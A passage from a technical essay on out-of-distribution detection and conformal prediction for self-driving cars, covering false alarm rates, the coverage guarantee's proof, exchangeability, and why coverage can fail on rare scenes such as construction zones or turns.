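At ten frames a second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour and has about 1,800 false alarms, or one every two seconds. If it braked for each one, it would be undrivable. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate f would have to fall to 0.0095%, or about one in 10,500 familiar frames.

The detector in this example would score well on a benchmark, with an FPR95 of 5% and an AUROC of at least 90%. Neither measure depends on π, so the problem would not show up in either.

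The rate of one OOD frame in 10,000 is an assumption, and OOD frames aren't evenly spaced. If a roadworks scene stays in view for 20 seconds, it fills 200 frames, and the same rate then means one such scene in about 56 hours of driving. The car needs only one timely alarm for those 200 frames.

### Combining frames over time

The simplest way to use this is to raise an alarm only after five suspicious frames in a row. If false alarms on different frames were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. The car would then have roughly one false alarm every 90 hours instead of 1,800 an hour. The detection rate would fall very little, because a scene with 200 frames gives many chances for five in a row. The rule delays an alarm by at least half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

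Real frames are far from independent, because frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. A brightly painted lorry that triggers the detector will probably keep triggering it while in view. Suppose all 1,800 false alarms come from objects like this, each in view for two seconds. They then form 90 runs of 20 frames, and the five-frame rule still leaves 90 false alarms an hour. The rule mainly removes false alarms caused by brief disturbances, such as sensor noise or a flash of sunlight.

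The same is true of misses. A detection rate of 95% could mean that the detector misses a few frames in each OOD scene but catches the scene in the others, or that it misses one scene in twenty from beginning to end. If an excavator's features look like a truck's, waiting for more frames won't change that.

Later frames help when they contain new information. A cone returns about 25 times as many lidar points at 10 metres as at 50 metres, because the points are five times denser both horizontally and vertically. The detector may recognise the cone as the car approaches, but by then there is less room to stop. Engineers have to count false alarms per hour and missed scenes on continuous recordings to find out how much waiting helps, because the error rate on single frames doesn't measure how errors cluster.

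### Why familiar data alone cannot guarantee detection

Prashant and Easwaran, in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, observe that a detector's performance is hard to guarantee because it is hard to characterise what makes an input OOD. More familiar data doesn't solve this by itself.

Let S be the set of inputs on which the detector raises no alarm. S has to include most familiar inputs, or there will be too many false alarms, but the detector misses any OOD input that falls in S. If S extends even slightly beyond the support of the training distribution, all the OOD inputs could fall in that extra region, and the detector would miss every one. The training data can't rule this out because it contains no OOD inputs. Preventing it would require S to match the support exactly, and a finite number of examples can't determine the support's boundary when inputs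 vary continuously.

Detection is even worse if some OOD inputs look exactly like familiar ones. Suppose 40% of OOD inputs do, and the detector raises false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. It will catch only 5% of the lookalikes, so even if it catches all the others, its detection rate will be 62%.

Detection becomes possible under an assumption that keeps OOD inputs away from these gaps, such as a minimum distance between OOD and familiar inputs. If every OOD input is more than a distance r from every familiar one, and every familiar input is within r of a training example, then an alarm for any input farther than r from all training examples makes no mistakes. But the number of examples this requires grows rapidly with the number of features. Dividing each feature into ten steps gives 1,000 cells for three features and 10²⁰ for twenty.

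Another possibility is that OOD inputs are spread out. Suppose the extra region of S makes up 1% of the possible inputs, and OOD inputs are at most three times as concentrated anywhere as they would be if spread evenly. The detector then misses at most 3% of them. The problem is also much easier if there are few possible inputs. Eight kinds of weather and twelve kinds of road make 96 combinations, and engineers can list the ones that occurred in training.

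Every practical detector relies on some assumption about what anomalies look like. Vojíř and colleagues reject artificial outliers because using them means making such an assumption, but their detector, PixOOD, still relies on a milder one. It reduces each image patch to two numbers, a classifier score and the distance to typical training patches, and models the numbers for unfamiliar patches with a very wide bell curve. PixOOD will therefore classify an excavator wheel as familiar if it gets the same two numbers as a truck wheel.

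### Whether to detect unfamiliar inputs or errors

Guérin and colleagues want researchers to score a monitor by the errors it catches instead of by OOD labels. Their test on brightened photographs shows how much the two targets can differ. The classifier was right on 94% of the originals and on 80% after the first step of brightening. In a set of 100 originals and 100 brightened photographs, with all the brightened ones labeled OOD, a perfect OOD detector would raise 100 alarms, and 80 of them would reject a correct answer. It would catch 20 of the 26 errors and miss the six on the originals.

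The objection has less force for new kinds of object. A segmentation network with 19 classes can't label a tree stump correctly, so every pixel of the stump is both unfamiliar and mislabelled. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason to mark such regions. Detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting wrong predictions mainly when a known object looks different. For example, PixOOD flagged a convertible with its roof down because nothing like it appears in Cityscapes. The anomaly track counts this as a false alarm because a convertible is a car. The alarm could well be correct if OOD means an input that the training process would almost never produce. Some benchmarks avoid penalising models that cope with changed conditions. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) includes tests in which known classes still count as familiar when their appearance changes.

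Defenders of OOD detection also argue that a right answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. Vojíř and colleagues write that a model's output on such data is at best without a guarantee and at worst arbitrary. If a model labels one snow-covered van correctly, that is weak evidence that it will get the next one right, and an engineer may reasonably prefer an alarm. Alarms on unfamiliar inputs also pick out recordings that people should label and add to the training data, whether or not the model got them right.

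In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) take a position between the two. They use the Mahalanobis distance as a measure of unfamiliarity to decide which outputs of a segmentation network to reject, and treat that choice as a trade-off between the network's performance and the handling of OOD inputs.

Scoring monitors by the model's errors, as Guérin and colleagues propose, seems better for deciding when a car should slow down, provided that each error is weighted by how much it would change the car's path. But monitors still need to be tested on unfamiliar inputs. A monitor trained on a model's recorded mistakes may learn that distant cyclists at dusk are risky. If the recordings were made before pavement delivery robots existed, however, they contain no mistakes involving them, and the monitor may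 be as confident about the robots as the model is.

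## How conformal prediction obtains its coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction also starts from a model's errors, but it uses them to set the margin around a prediction rather than to decide when to raise an alarm. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, according to the tutorial *Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2023). It needs only a trained model and some labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on.

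### The algorithm for one pedestrian

Suppose a car has a model that predicts where a pedestrian will be in three seconds. Its engineers want a region of ground that contains the pedestrian's true position at least 90% of the time, so they accept a miss rate of α = 0.1. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, calibrate pedestrian forecasts in essentially this way:

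1. Hold out a calibration set of n recorded crossings that played no part in training. Here n = 99.
2. Run the model on each recording up to some moment, and measure the distance between the predicted position and the pedestrian's true position three seconds later. This distance is the nonconformity score.
3. Sort the scores and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so it is the 90th smallest error.
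4. For each new pedestrian, draw a circle with that radius around the predicted position.

If the 90th smallest error is 1.2 metres, every new forecast gets a circle with a radius of 1.2 metres. The radius would be the same whether the nine larger errors were 1.3 metres or 40 metres. The next section explains why this matters for rare scenes.

The calibration set can be too small to produce a finite region. With eight recordings and a 90% coverage target, k is ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores. The method then treats the ninth score as infinite, so the region covers the whole plane. A finite region needs at least 9 recordings for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage.

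The model also has to be independent of the calibration set, as Barber, Candès and colleagues note in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. A network usually fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so errors measured on training data would give too small a radius. Calibrating two models and keeping the one with the smaller errors on the calibration set also voids the guarantee, because the choice depends on the calibration data.

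### Exchangeability

The guarantee depends on one assumption, that the examples are exchangeable. Examples Z₁, …, Z_m are exchangeable if, for every reordering σ, the list (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(m)) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Z_m). Informally, the examples are equally likely to have come in any order. For the pedestrian forecast, the list contains the 99 calibration examples and the new one.

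Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) examples are always exchangeable, but exchangeable examples can depend on each other. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example with two values that are each 0 or 1. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have probability 1/8 each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) have probability 3/8 each. Swapping the two values leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the values are exchangeable. But they aren't independent, because the second value is 1 with probability 1/2 overall and 3/4 when the first is 0.

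Exchangeability is weaker than i.i.d., but it still requires every example to have the same distribution. Some papers wrongly describe it as allowing each example to have its own. If swapping the first and last examples leaves the joint distribution unchanged, the first must have the same distribution as the last, and the same argument works for any other pair. Barber and colleagues list independent examples with different distributions as a violation of exchangeability. Engineers violate it in this way when they calibrate on daytime crossings and then use the radius at night. They can include both day and night in the data, but every example, including the new one, must have the same chance of being a night scene.

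Consecutive video frames cause a different problem. A camera that records ten frames a second can supply 99 examples from one slow crossing, and these will look much more like each other than like an example from the next pedestrian's crossing. Swapping that new example with one of the 99 would be obvious, so the list isn't exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) avoids this by calibrating on independently drawn trajectories and counting each one as a single example.

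### The proof by ranks

Let S₁, …, S_n be the calibration scores and S_{n+1} the new pedestrian's score, which the car can't compute yet because it doesn't know where the pedestrian will go. Because the model is fixed, every score comes from applying the same function to one example, so exchangeable examples give exchangeable scores. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

Because the scores are exchangeable, S_{n+1} is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the scores are sorted together. Its chance of being among the k smallest is therefore k/(n + 1). The rest of the proof does not need exchangeability.

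The car has to compare the new score with the calibration scores alone, but this gives the same answer. If S_{n+1} is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, at most k − 1 calibration scores are below it, so it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, q. If it isn't among the k smallest, at least k calibration scores are below it, so it is larger than q. The pedestrian's true position is inside the circle exactly when S_{n+1} ≤ q, and so

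P(true position in the circle) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

For n = 99 and α = 0.1, the coverage is exactly 90/100. In general, rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage. Equal scores can raise it further but can't lower it below 1 − α.

The "+1" in the rank accounts for the new example, and it matters most for small calibration sets. With 20 recordings and a 90% target, the conformal rank is ⌈0.9 × 21⌉ = ⌈18.9⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the 19th smallest error. The new example's error has a 19/21 chance of being among the 19 smallest of all 21, which gives 90.5% coverage. Without the "+1", the rank would be 18, and coverage would be only 18/21, or 85.7%.

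The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. A model that predicts that every pedestrian will stand still gets the same 90% guarantee, although someone walking at 1.4 metres per second will be 4.2 metres from the predicted position after three seconds. If the 90th smallest error is 5 metres, the circle covers about 79 square metres of road, compared with 4.5 for the model whose radius was 1.2 metres. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even random scores give valid coverage, but the regions are then useless. A 90% guarantee is therefore no evidence that a model predicts well, and the size of the region is a better indication.

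### Coverage with a single calibration set

The 90% is an average over both new pedestrians and calibration sets, because a different 99 recordings would have given a different radius. Engineers would have to collect 99 new recordings, recompute the radius, test it on one new pedestrian, and repeat this many times to observe that average directly. In practice they calibrate once, and the car may use that radius for months, so the relevant quantity is C, the share of future pedestrians that this radius covers.

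For i.i.d. examples and continuous scores, C has a known distribution. Replace each calibration score by the share of all pedestrians who would have a smaller error. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original errors looked like, and C is the k-th smallest of them. The k-th smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, which is Beta(90, 10) here. Its mean is 0.9 and its variance is

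α(1 − α)/(n + 2) = 0.09/101 ≈ 0.00089,

so the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points.

With 99 recordings, C is below 90% for about 46% of calibration sets and below 85% for about 6%. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, also warn that a user who asks for 90% may see coverage closer to 85% when the calibration set is small. More data narrows the spread slowly, and with 999 recordings the standard deviation is still about 0.9 percentage points.

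Engineers can also guard against an unlucky calibration set by using a higher rank. If they take the 95th smallest of the 99 errors instead of the 90th, C follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution and is at least 90% for about 97.5% of calibration sets. This makes the circle larger and raises average coverage to 95%.

Checking the coverage on test data adds more noise, as *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) points out. If the engineers calibrate on 99 pedestrians and test on 100 others, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points, so a result of 86% would not be unusual even if every assumption held.

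The Beta distribution requires i.i.d. data, not just exchangeable data. In an extreme case, an archive contains 100 crossings with different errors, and the engineers pick 99 at random for calibration and test on the one left over. The examples are exchangeable, so the average coverage is 90%. But each calibration set leaves only one possible test crossing, which the circle either covers or misses, so coverage is 100% for 90 of the 100 possible calibration sets and zero for the other ten.

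### Whole paths and groups of pedestrians

A planner needs predictions of where the pedestrian might be throughout the next three seconds, not just at the end. Lindemann and colleagues calibrate each of T moments at a miss rate of α/T. The chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the whole path stays inside its regions with probability at least 1 − α. This requires far more data than calibrating a single moment. For six moments, the rank is ⌈100 × (1 − 0.1/6)⌉ = 99, so each radius is the largest of the 99 errors. For 30 moments, the rank is 100, which exceeds the number of errors, so the regions are infinite. The engineers would need at least 299 recordings to make them finite.

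*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) also computes a separate threshold for each moment, so the regions can grow later in the forecast, but it doesn't divide the miss rate among those moments. Each region therefore has its own coverage guarantee, but the chance that a vehicle stays inside all of them may be lower.

A single score for the whole path avoids the division. For example, engineers can divide the error at each moment by a typical error for that moment, fixed in advance, and take the largest result as the score. The 90th smallest of 99 scores is then enough for any number of moments. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) uses a normalised score on complete trajectories to cover every moment at once. Lindemann and colleagues suggest a similar method for several pedestrians, scoring the scene by the largest error for anyone in it.

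### Object boxes

The same algorithm can put a margin around an object detector's boxes. The score can be the largest of the four distances, in pixels, between the predicted and true edges of a box. If the 90th smallest score is 6 pixels, moving every edge outwards by 6 pixels gives a box that contains the whole true box with at least 90% probability. Calibrating each edge separately would require dividing the miss rate by four to keep the same guarantee, which raises the rank from 90 to 98. Computing these scores requires a predicted box, so the guarantee doesn't cover objects the detector never found, a problem discussed in a later section.

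A fixed margin suits some objects badly. Six pixels is a lot for a distant pedestrian 20 pixels tall and very little for a nearby lorry that fills half the image. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a scaled score,

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / σ(x),

where f(x) is the prediction and σ(x) is an estimate of how large the error will probably be, learned from the training data. The interval becomes f(x) ± qσ(x), so it is narrow where the model expects small errors and wide elsewhere. A poor estimate σ(x) makes the margins inefficient, but the coverage averaged over all objects stays the same, because the rank proof works for any score.

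Margins can also depend on an object's class. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) distinguishes calibrating on all objects together from calibrating a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds make sense if errors are larger for lorries than for pedestrians, but the true class is not available when the car sets the margin, so the label also needs a guarantee.

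### Label sets

A conformal classifier outputs a set of possible labels instead of one. Angelopoulos and Bates define the score as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. If the calibration threshold is q, the set for a new object contains every class to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose q = 0.7, so a class needs a probability of at least 30% to enter the set. A vehicle that the classifier rates as 55% van, 38% truck and 7% other classes gets the set {van, truck}. A vehicle rated 97% van gets the set {van}. The set contains the true class at least 90% of the time on average, even if the classifier's probabilities are far too high or too low, because calibration uses only the order of the scores.

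If no class reaches the threshold, the prediction set is empty. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* then adds the most probable class, which can only increase coverage. The tests of softmax scores showed that an unfamiliar object can get a confident wrong label, so checking for empty sets can miss unfamiliar objects.

*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies conformal prediction to both class labels and bounding boxes, using the driving datasets Cityscapes and BDD100K and the general dataset COCO. The method first computes a label set with 99% coverage, then a box interval with about 90% coverage that is wide enough for every class in the set. If label misses and box misses are independent, both the label and the box are right at least 0.99 × 0.9 = 89.1% of the time. Without that assumption, the bound is still 89%, because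 the two miss rates add up to at most 11%.

### Advantages over a fitted error distribution

Engineers could instead fit a bell curve to the errors and compute a 90% region from it. This works well if the errors follow a bell curve, but a pedestrian at the kerb often either waits or crosses, so the errors can form two separate groups. Suppose the model always predicts waiting, and the 99 calibration errors are 85 of about 0.2 metres and 14 of about 4 metres. A circular bell curve with the same average squared error gives a 90% radius of 2.3 metres. That circle covers the people who wait, about 86%, and misses everyone who crosses. The conformal radius is the 90th smallest error, about 4 metres, which covers both groups.

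The conformal guarantee also holds for finite calibration sets, whereas many statistical guarantees are only approximate and improve with more data. It holds for any predictor, including one the engineers bought and can't inspect, as long as they can run it on new examples. Computing the threshold requires sorting the calibration scores once before the car drives, and drawing the circle takes almost no time on the road.

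The main drawback is that engineers can't use the held-out data for training. Full conformal prediction avoids holding data out. It adds the new input to the training set with each possible answer in turn, retrains the model each time, and keeps the answers that fit well enough. So much retraining is normally far too slow. To reduce the computation, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu first discard unlikely labels and then update only a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network. This takes about 30 milliseconds per image with 1,000 classes, nearly a third of the time available to a car that processes ten frames a second. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that full conformal prediction has no general counterpart to the Beta result, so an unlucky dataset could leave nearly all future cases uncovered.

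Engineers usually gain more from choosing a better score. For the pedestrian at the kerb, a circle with a 4-metre radius covers 50 square metres, most of it road where nobody will be. If a second model predicts where the pedestrian would be after crossing, the score can be the distance from the pedestrian's actual position to the closer of the two predicted positions. Angelopoulos and colleagues set this idea as an exercise. If the 90th smallest score is then 0.4 metres, the region is two circles with a total area of about 1 square metre, and the guarantee is still 90%.

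## Why a coverage guarantee says little about rare scenes

A conformal region can meet a 99% target and still miss the true value in every construction zone. The guarantee is an average over all scenes, so success on ordinary streets can offset failure in rare scenes, even when the calibration and test examples are exchangeable. The car can also meet scenes unlike anything in the calibration data, and then the guarantee's rank-based proof no longer applies.

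### Rare scenes inside the average

Let ε be the share of driving that a rare kind of scene makes up, and α the overall miss rate that the engineers accept. Misses in the rare scenes are only part of all misses, so

α ≥ P(miss) ≥ P(miss in a rare scene) = ε × P(miss, given a rare scene).

Dividing by ε gives

P(miss, given a rare scene) ≤ α/ε.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) applies this argument to groups of any kind. It describes a doctor whose 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as older patients get more than 95% coverage. If ε is no larger than α, the limit on the failure rate is at least 100%, so the guarantee allows the regions to fail every time.

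Suppose construction zones make up 0.5% of scenes and marginal coverage is 99%. The upper bound on the miss rate in those zones, α/ε, is then 0.01/0.005 = 2, which is no limit because a miss rate can't exceed 1. The prediction regions could miss in every construction zone and still reach 99% coverage overall by covering about 99.5% of other scenes (0.99/0.995).

Split conformal prediction can meet a 99% coverage target and still fail in every construction zone. With 999 calibration recordings, the circle around each forecast position has a radius equal to the 990th smallest error. About five of the recordings will come from such zones. If the model's forecasts are always worse in zones than elsewhere, those five errors are the largest in the set. The 990th error then comes from an ordinary street, and the circle is too small for every pedestrian in a zone. This happens for about 97% of calibration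 sets, since only about 3% contain ten or more zone recordings. The size of the zone errors doesn't affect the radius, so the guarantee is the same whether the model slightly misplaces a worker or predicts that a van will drive through a closed lane.

In real scenes, errors inside and outside zones usually overlap, so coverage falls less sharply. If errors follow an exponential distribution and are typically twice as large in zones as elsewhere, a radius that covers 99% of all pedestrians still covers about 90% of those in zones. If they are five times as large, it covers about 62%.

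Coverage has also differed between groups in practice. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, tested a spam filter with a 5% error target. Over eight runs, it made errors on 9.1% of spam and 3.6% of ordinary email. Spam made up about 39% of the messages, so the guarantee limited its error rate to about 13%. The guarantee would not limit the error rate of a group that made up 0.5% of messages. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, calibrated a classifier for seven skin conditions on 500 images. It met its overall coverage target only because ordinary moles had more coverage than necessary. The other six classes, including melanoma, had less than the target.

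Engineers could raise marginal coverage until α/ε is small enough. The table shows what 90% coverage in the rare scenes requires. The last row uses the combined share that Xu and colleagues at Waymo estimated for all their rare-scene categories.

| Share of driving | Miss rate that 99% marginal coverage allows | Marginal coverage that ensures 90% in these scenes | Fewest recordings for a finite region |
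|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99% | 99 |
| 5% | 20% | 99.5% | 199 |
| 1% | 100% | 99.9% | 999 |
| 0.5% | 100% | 99.95% | 1,999 |
| 0.03% | 100% | 99.997% | 33,333 |

Collecting enough recordings is manageable, but the resulting regions may be too large to use. With 1,999 recordings and a target of 99.95%, the radius of each region is the largest error in the set. If that error is 40 metres, every pedestrian on every street gets a circle 80 metres across, and the car can hardly move.

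The α/ε bound applies to a specified kind of scene. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, derives a version that doesn't require specifying one. For any share δ, coverage is at least 1 − α/δ on all but a share δ of inputs. At 99% marginal coverage, this means at least 80% coverage on all but 5% of scenes, but the bound gives no information about the worst 1%.

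Colombo also gives a bound that uses V, the variance of coverage from one input to another. Coverage is at least

1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ)

on all but a share δ of inputs. In Colombo's tests on four datasets with a 95% target, the estimates of V averaged between 0.007 and 0.015, depending on the dataset and method. Even with V = 0.007, the bound is below zero for δ = 0.5%. A kind of scene that makes up 0.5% of inputs and always fails adds only about 0.0045 to V, so variances this small can't rule one out.

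### When driving differs from the calibration data

So far, we have assumed that construction zones are as common in the calibration data as on the road. If they aren't, coverage can fall below its target even on average. How far it can fall depends on the total variation distance, d(P, Q), between the distribution of the calibration data, P, and the distribution the car encounters, Q. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same examples.

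Take one calibration set and the radius it gives. Let A be the event that a pedestrian's true position falls outside the circle. By the definition of the distance, Q(A) ≤ P(A) + d(P, Q). On average over calibration sets, P(A) is at most α, so

coverage in use ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q).

If 5% of the scenes the car meets are of a new kind and the rest follow the same distribution as the calibration data, the total variation distance between the driving and calibration distributions is 0.05, and a 90% coverage target still guarantees at least 85%. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber and colleagues prove a more general bound that lets each calibration example have its own distribution. If the examples are independent, coverage falls below the target by at most twice the average distance between a calibration example's distribution and the new example's.

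They also show that the distance between the distributions of the errors can replace the distance between the distributions of the full examples, and that it is never larger and can be much smaller. For example, a new camera may change every pixel, which puts the distance between the images close to 1, while the forecasts and their errors stay almost the same. But engineers need true values from the new conditions to measure the distance between errors, and they don't have those values before the car drives there.

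For a kind of scene outside the support of the calibration distribution, the bound can look useless or reassuring depending on what the engineers average over. If Q contains only such scenes, the distance is 1, because the calibration distribution gives them probability 0, and the bound is −α. Coverage could then be zero. It could also be high if the road users happen to behave as the model predicts, but nothing in the guarantee implies that they will. If these scenes make up one in 10,000 of everything the fleet meets, the distance for the whole fleet is only 0.0001, and a 99% target still ensures at least 98.99% coverage.

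An operator who monitors average coverage would probably not notice that forecasts fail on rare scenes. A million forecasts at 99% coverage normally include about 10,000 misses. If 100 of the forecasts come from scenes outside the support and all of them miss, the expected total rises to 10,099. Chance alone moves the total by about 100 in either direction, even if the forecasts are independent. The choice of calibration set has a larger effect. With 9,999 calibration recordings, true coverage typically differs from 99% by about 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 misses in a million.

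Counting misses separately for each kind of scene helps, but a person or a program has to sort the scenes first. If a program sorts them and doesn't recognise a construction zone, it will count that zone's misses under ordinary streets.

### Why no method can promise coverage for every scene

Ideally, each scene's region would contain the true value with 90% probability. Statisticians call this conditional coverage, and no method can guarantee it in a useful form without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Vovk proves this with an argument adapted from a 2014 result by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. If a method has 90% conditional coverage under every possible distribution, its region is infinitely large at least 90% of the time at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly. If the method outputs a set of labels instead, each possible label has to be in the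 set at least 90% of the time, so with ten classes the set contains at least nine labels on average.

Suppose a method draws finite circles more than 10% of the time for workers near one particular arrangement of cones. If that arrangement makes up one scene in a million, 999 calibration recordings will contain no example of it 99.9% of the time. Now suppose a second world is identical except that a worker near these cones is equally likely to be anywhere within many kilometres three seconds later. The calibration data almost always look the same in both worlds, so the method draws finite circles about as often in the second world, where they nearly always miss. Its miss rate near these cones is then above 10%, which breaks the guarantee. To keep the guarantee in both worlds, the method has to draw infinite circles near these cones at least 90% of the time.

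The figure of 90% can't be any higher, because a useless method reaches it exactly. The method ignores the cameras and outputs the entire plane nine times out of ten and an empty region the tenth time, which gives it 90% conditional coverage in every scene.

The result doesn't apply to inputs that recur exactly, because engineers could calibrate on the repeats alone. Any digital image could in principle recur, since there are only finitely many, but the chance is so small that the calibration set will contain no repeats, and the argument works almost unchanged.

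Settling for 90% coverage in every group of scenes above a certain size hardly helps. In their work on conditional inference, Barber and colleagues prove that if the groups can be anything that makes up at least 0.5% of scenes, no method can do essentially better than raising marginal coverage to 99.95%, as in the table. The requirement is demanding because "every group" includes groups that nobody would name in advance, such as the exact scenes on which the model does worst. A method can guarantee coverage for a short list of named groups if it has enough examples of each, as the next section explains.

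Useful regions become possible again with assumptions. A common one is smoothness, which means that similar inputs have similar distributions of outcomes. A method can then learn about a new scene from similar scenes, and its coverage in each scene approaches the target as the data grow. The assumption may be reasonable for a pedestrian on an ordinary pavement, but it's doubtful in a construction zone. When a worker turns a paddle from STOP to SLOW, only a few pixels change, but the waiting vehicles start to move.

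### How driving breaks exchangeability

Even the marginal guarantee depends on exchangeability, which driving data violate in several ways. The most common is that frames from the same drive resemble each other. Suppose engineers calibrate on 1,000 frames from ten drives, with a 99% target, and the model's error is constant within each drive because it depends on the weather and the neighbourhood. The threshold is the 991st smallest error, which comes from the hardest drive. With probability 1/11, a new drive is harder than all ten, and the prediction region misses on every frame. Coverage on new drives is therefore only about 91%, because the 1,000 frames provide only ten independent examples.

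The engineers would miss this if they shuffled all the frames from the ten drives and held some back for testing. Frames from each drive would almost certainly end up in both the calibration set and the test set, and measured coverage would be about 100%. They need to test on drives that contributed no frames to the calibration set.

Driving conditions also change over time. Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals for Australian electricity use fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch as the data drifted. The same could happen to a fleet that calibrates in summer and drives into winter, or to one in a city where a scooter-hire company has just opened.

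A radius of 1.2 metres describes the errors of one version of the predictor. A software update may change those errors, even if it makes the predictor better on average. Engineers can recompute the radius by running the new version on the old recordings, without any new driving.

Developers can't use recorded drives to recompute how people would have reacted to a new version of the car's driving software. Suppose the recordings come from drivers who kept their speed past people waiting at the kerb, and 95% of those people stayed where they were. A predicted region covering only the kerb where they stood then has 95% coverage. If a more cautious car slows down early and 30% of the people cross in response, coverage falls to 70%, even though the street, the pedestrians and the predictor haven't changed.

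The size of the regions can have a similar effect. With smaller circles, a planner may pass closer to people, who may step back or stop. Engineers therefore can't choose a radius from recordings and assume people will behave the same way once the car uses it. They have to collect new recordings with the new planner, whose caution may depend on the radius.

### Straight driving and turns

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) measured the effect of a shift directly, using 49,787 recorded paths from nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. A rule predicted where each road user would be in six seconds by assuming constant speed and direction. The conformal region was a circle around the predicted position, with a 90% coverage target.

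When Long and colleagues split the paths at random, using 1,000 for calibration and the rest for testing, coverage averaged 90.1% with a radius of 24.0 metres. When they calibrated on straight driving and tested on turns, the radius was 20.3 metres and coverage was 66.9%. They repeated this with 1,000 calibration sets, and coverage on turns never reached 90%. The total variation bound implies that the distance between the error distributions for straights and turns is at least 0.23.

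Moving to another country had almost no effect on the error, whose 90th percentile was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 metres in the other. The streets of Boston and Singapore look very different, but the rule doesn't use images, and road users who keep going straight are equally easy to predict in both cities. A detector of unfamiliar images could well flag the change of city, which did no harm here, and miss the harmful change from straights to turns.

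The same figures also show the effect of averaging coverage over all scenes. On turns, the 90th percentile of the error was 29.7 metres, which is larger than the 24.0-metre radius from the random split. Coverage on turns was therefore below 90%, even though the calibration data included turns.

The rule can't predict a turn that hasn't begun, so this test probably exaggerates how badly a good learned predictor would do. A correct map would show a learned predictor that the road bends. However, the learned predictors that Bahari and colleagues tested often predicted paths that ran straight off bent roads, and in a construction zone the map may be wrong. The random split also makes the test easier, because nuScenes has only 1,000 scenes, with about 50 paths each on average, and paths from the same scene were usually in both the calibration and the test set. The 90.1% therefore measures coverage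 for new road users in familiar scenes, and coverage in new scenes could be lower.

### Stable coverage on new pedestrian scenes

Zhang and Alanwar (2026), in *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, report results that seem to contradict this. They trained pedestrian predictors on four of five recorded scenes and tested each on the scene left out. With a 90% target, coverage on the five scenes ranged from 89.5% to 94.5% and averaged 90.9%. They conclude that conformal coverage holds up under a strong shift between scenes.

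But for each scene they had left out, they calibrated on half of its data and tested on the other half. The scene was new to the predictor, but the calibration and test data both came from it. In that case, coverage is guaranteed to be near 90% for any predictor, however poor. To test whether coverage holds when the scene changes, they would have had to calibrate on the four training scenes and test on the fifth.

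The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that coverage can be right in a place where the predictor has never trained, if an operator collects labelled recordings there before relying on the regions. Mehrtens and colleagues found the same with tissue images. Coverage fell below its target on images from new clinics and returned to it after they recalibrated on 1,000 images from those clinics. A car that drives into an unexpected construction zone has no labelled recordings of it, so its operator cannot recalibrate for that zone beforehand.

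The scenes differed much more in the size of the regions than in coverage. Zhang and Alanwar's regions for whole paths have 24 dimensions, two for each of 12 moments. Coverage was 89.0% on one scene and 90.4% on another, but the region's volume was about 10¹⁶ times larger on the first, which makes each side roughly five times as long. Some of this difference may come from how people move in the two scenes rather than from how unfamiliar the scenes were to the predictor.

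In a separate test on nuScenes, Zhang and Alanwar did change the distribution between calibration and testing. They calibrated on vehicles moving slower than 5 metres per second. Coverage was 89.7% on other slow vehicles and 99.8% on faster ones. They conclude that a change of speed never causes too little coverage.

This test went in only one direction, from harder cases to easier ones. Zhang and Alanwar attribute the 99.8% coverage to fast vehicles following straighter, more predictable paths. They don't report the reverse test. Calibrating on fast vehicles for 90% coverage would have given a lower threshold than the one that covered 99.8% of them, so coverage on slow vehicles would have been at most about 89.7%. How much lower depends on the errors for slow vehicles, such as a stopped car that suddenly sets off.

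## Conformal methods for changed conditions, and what each must know

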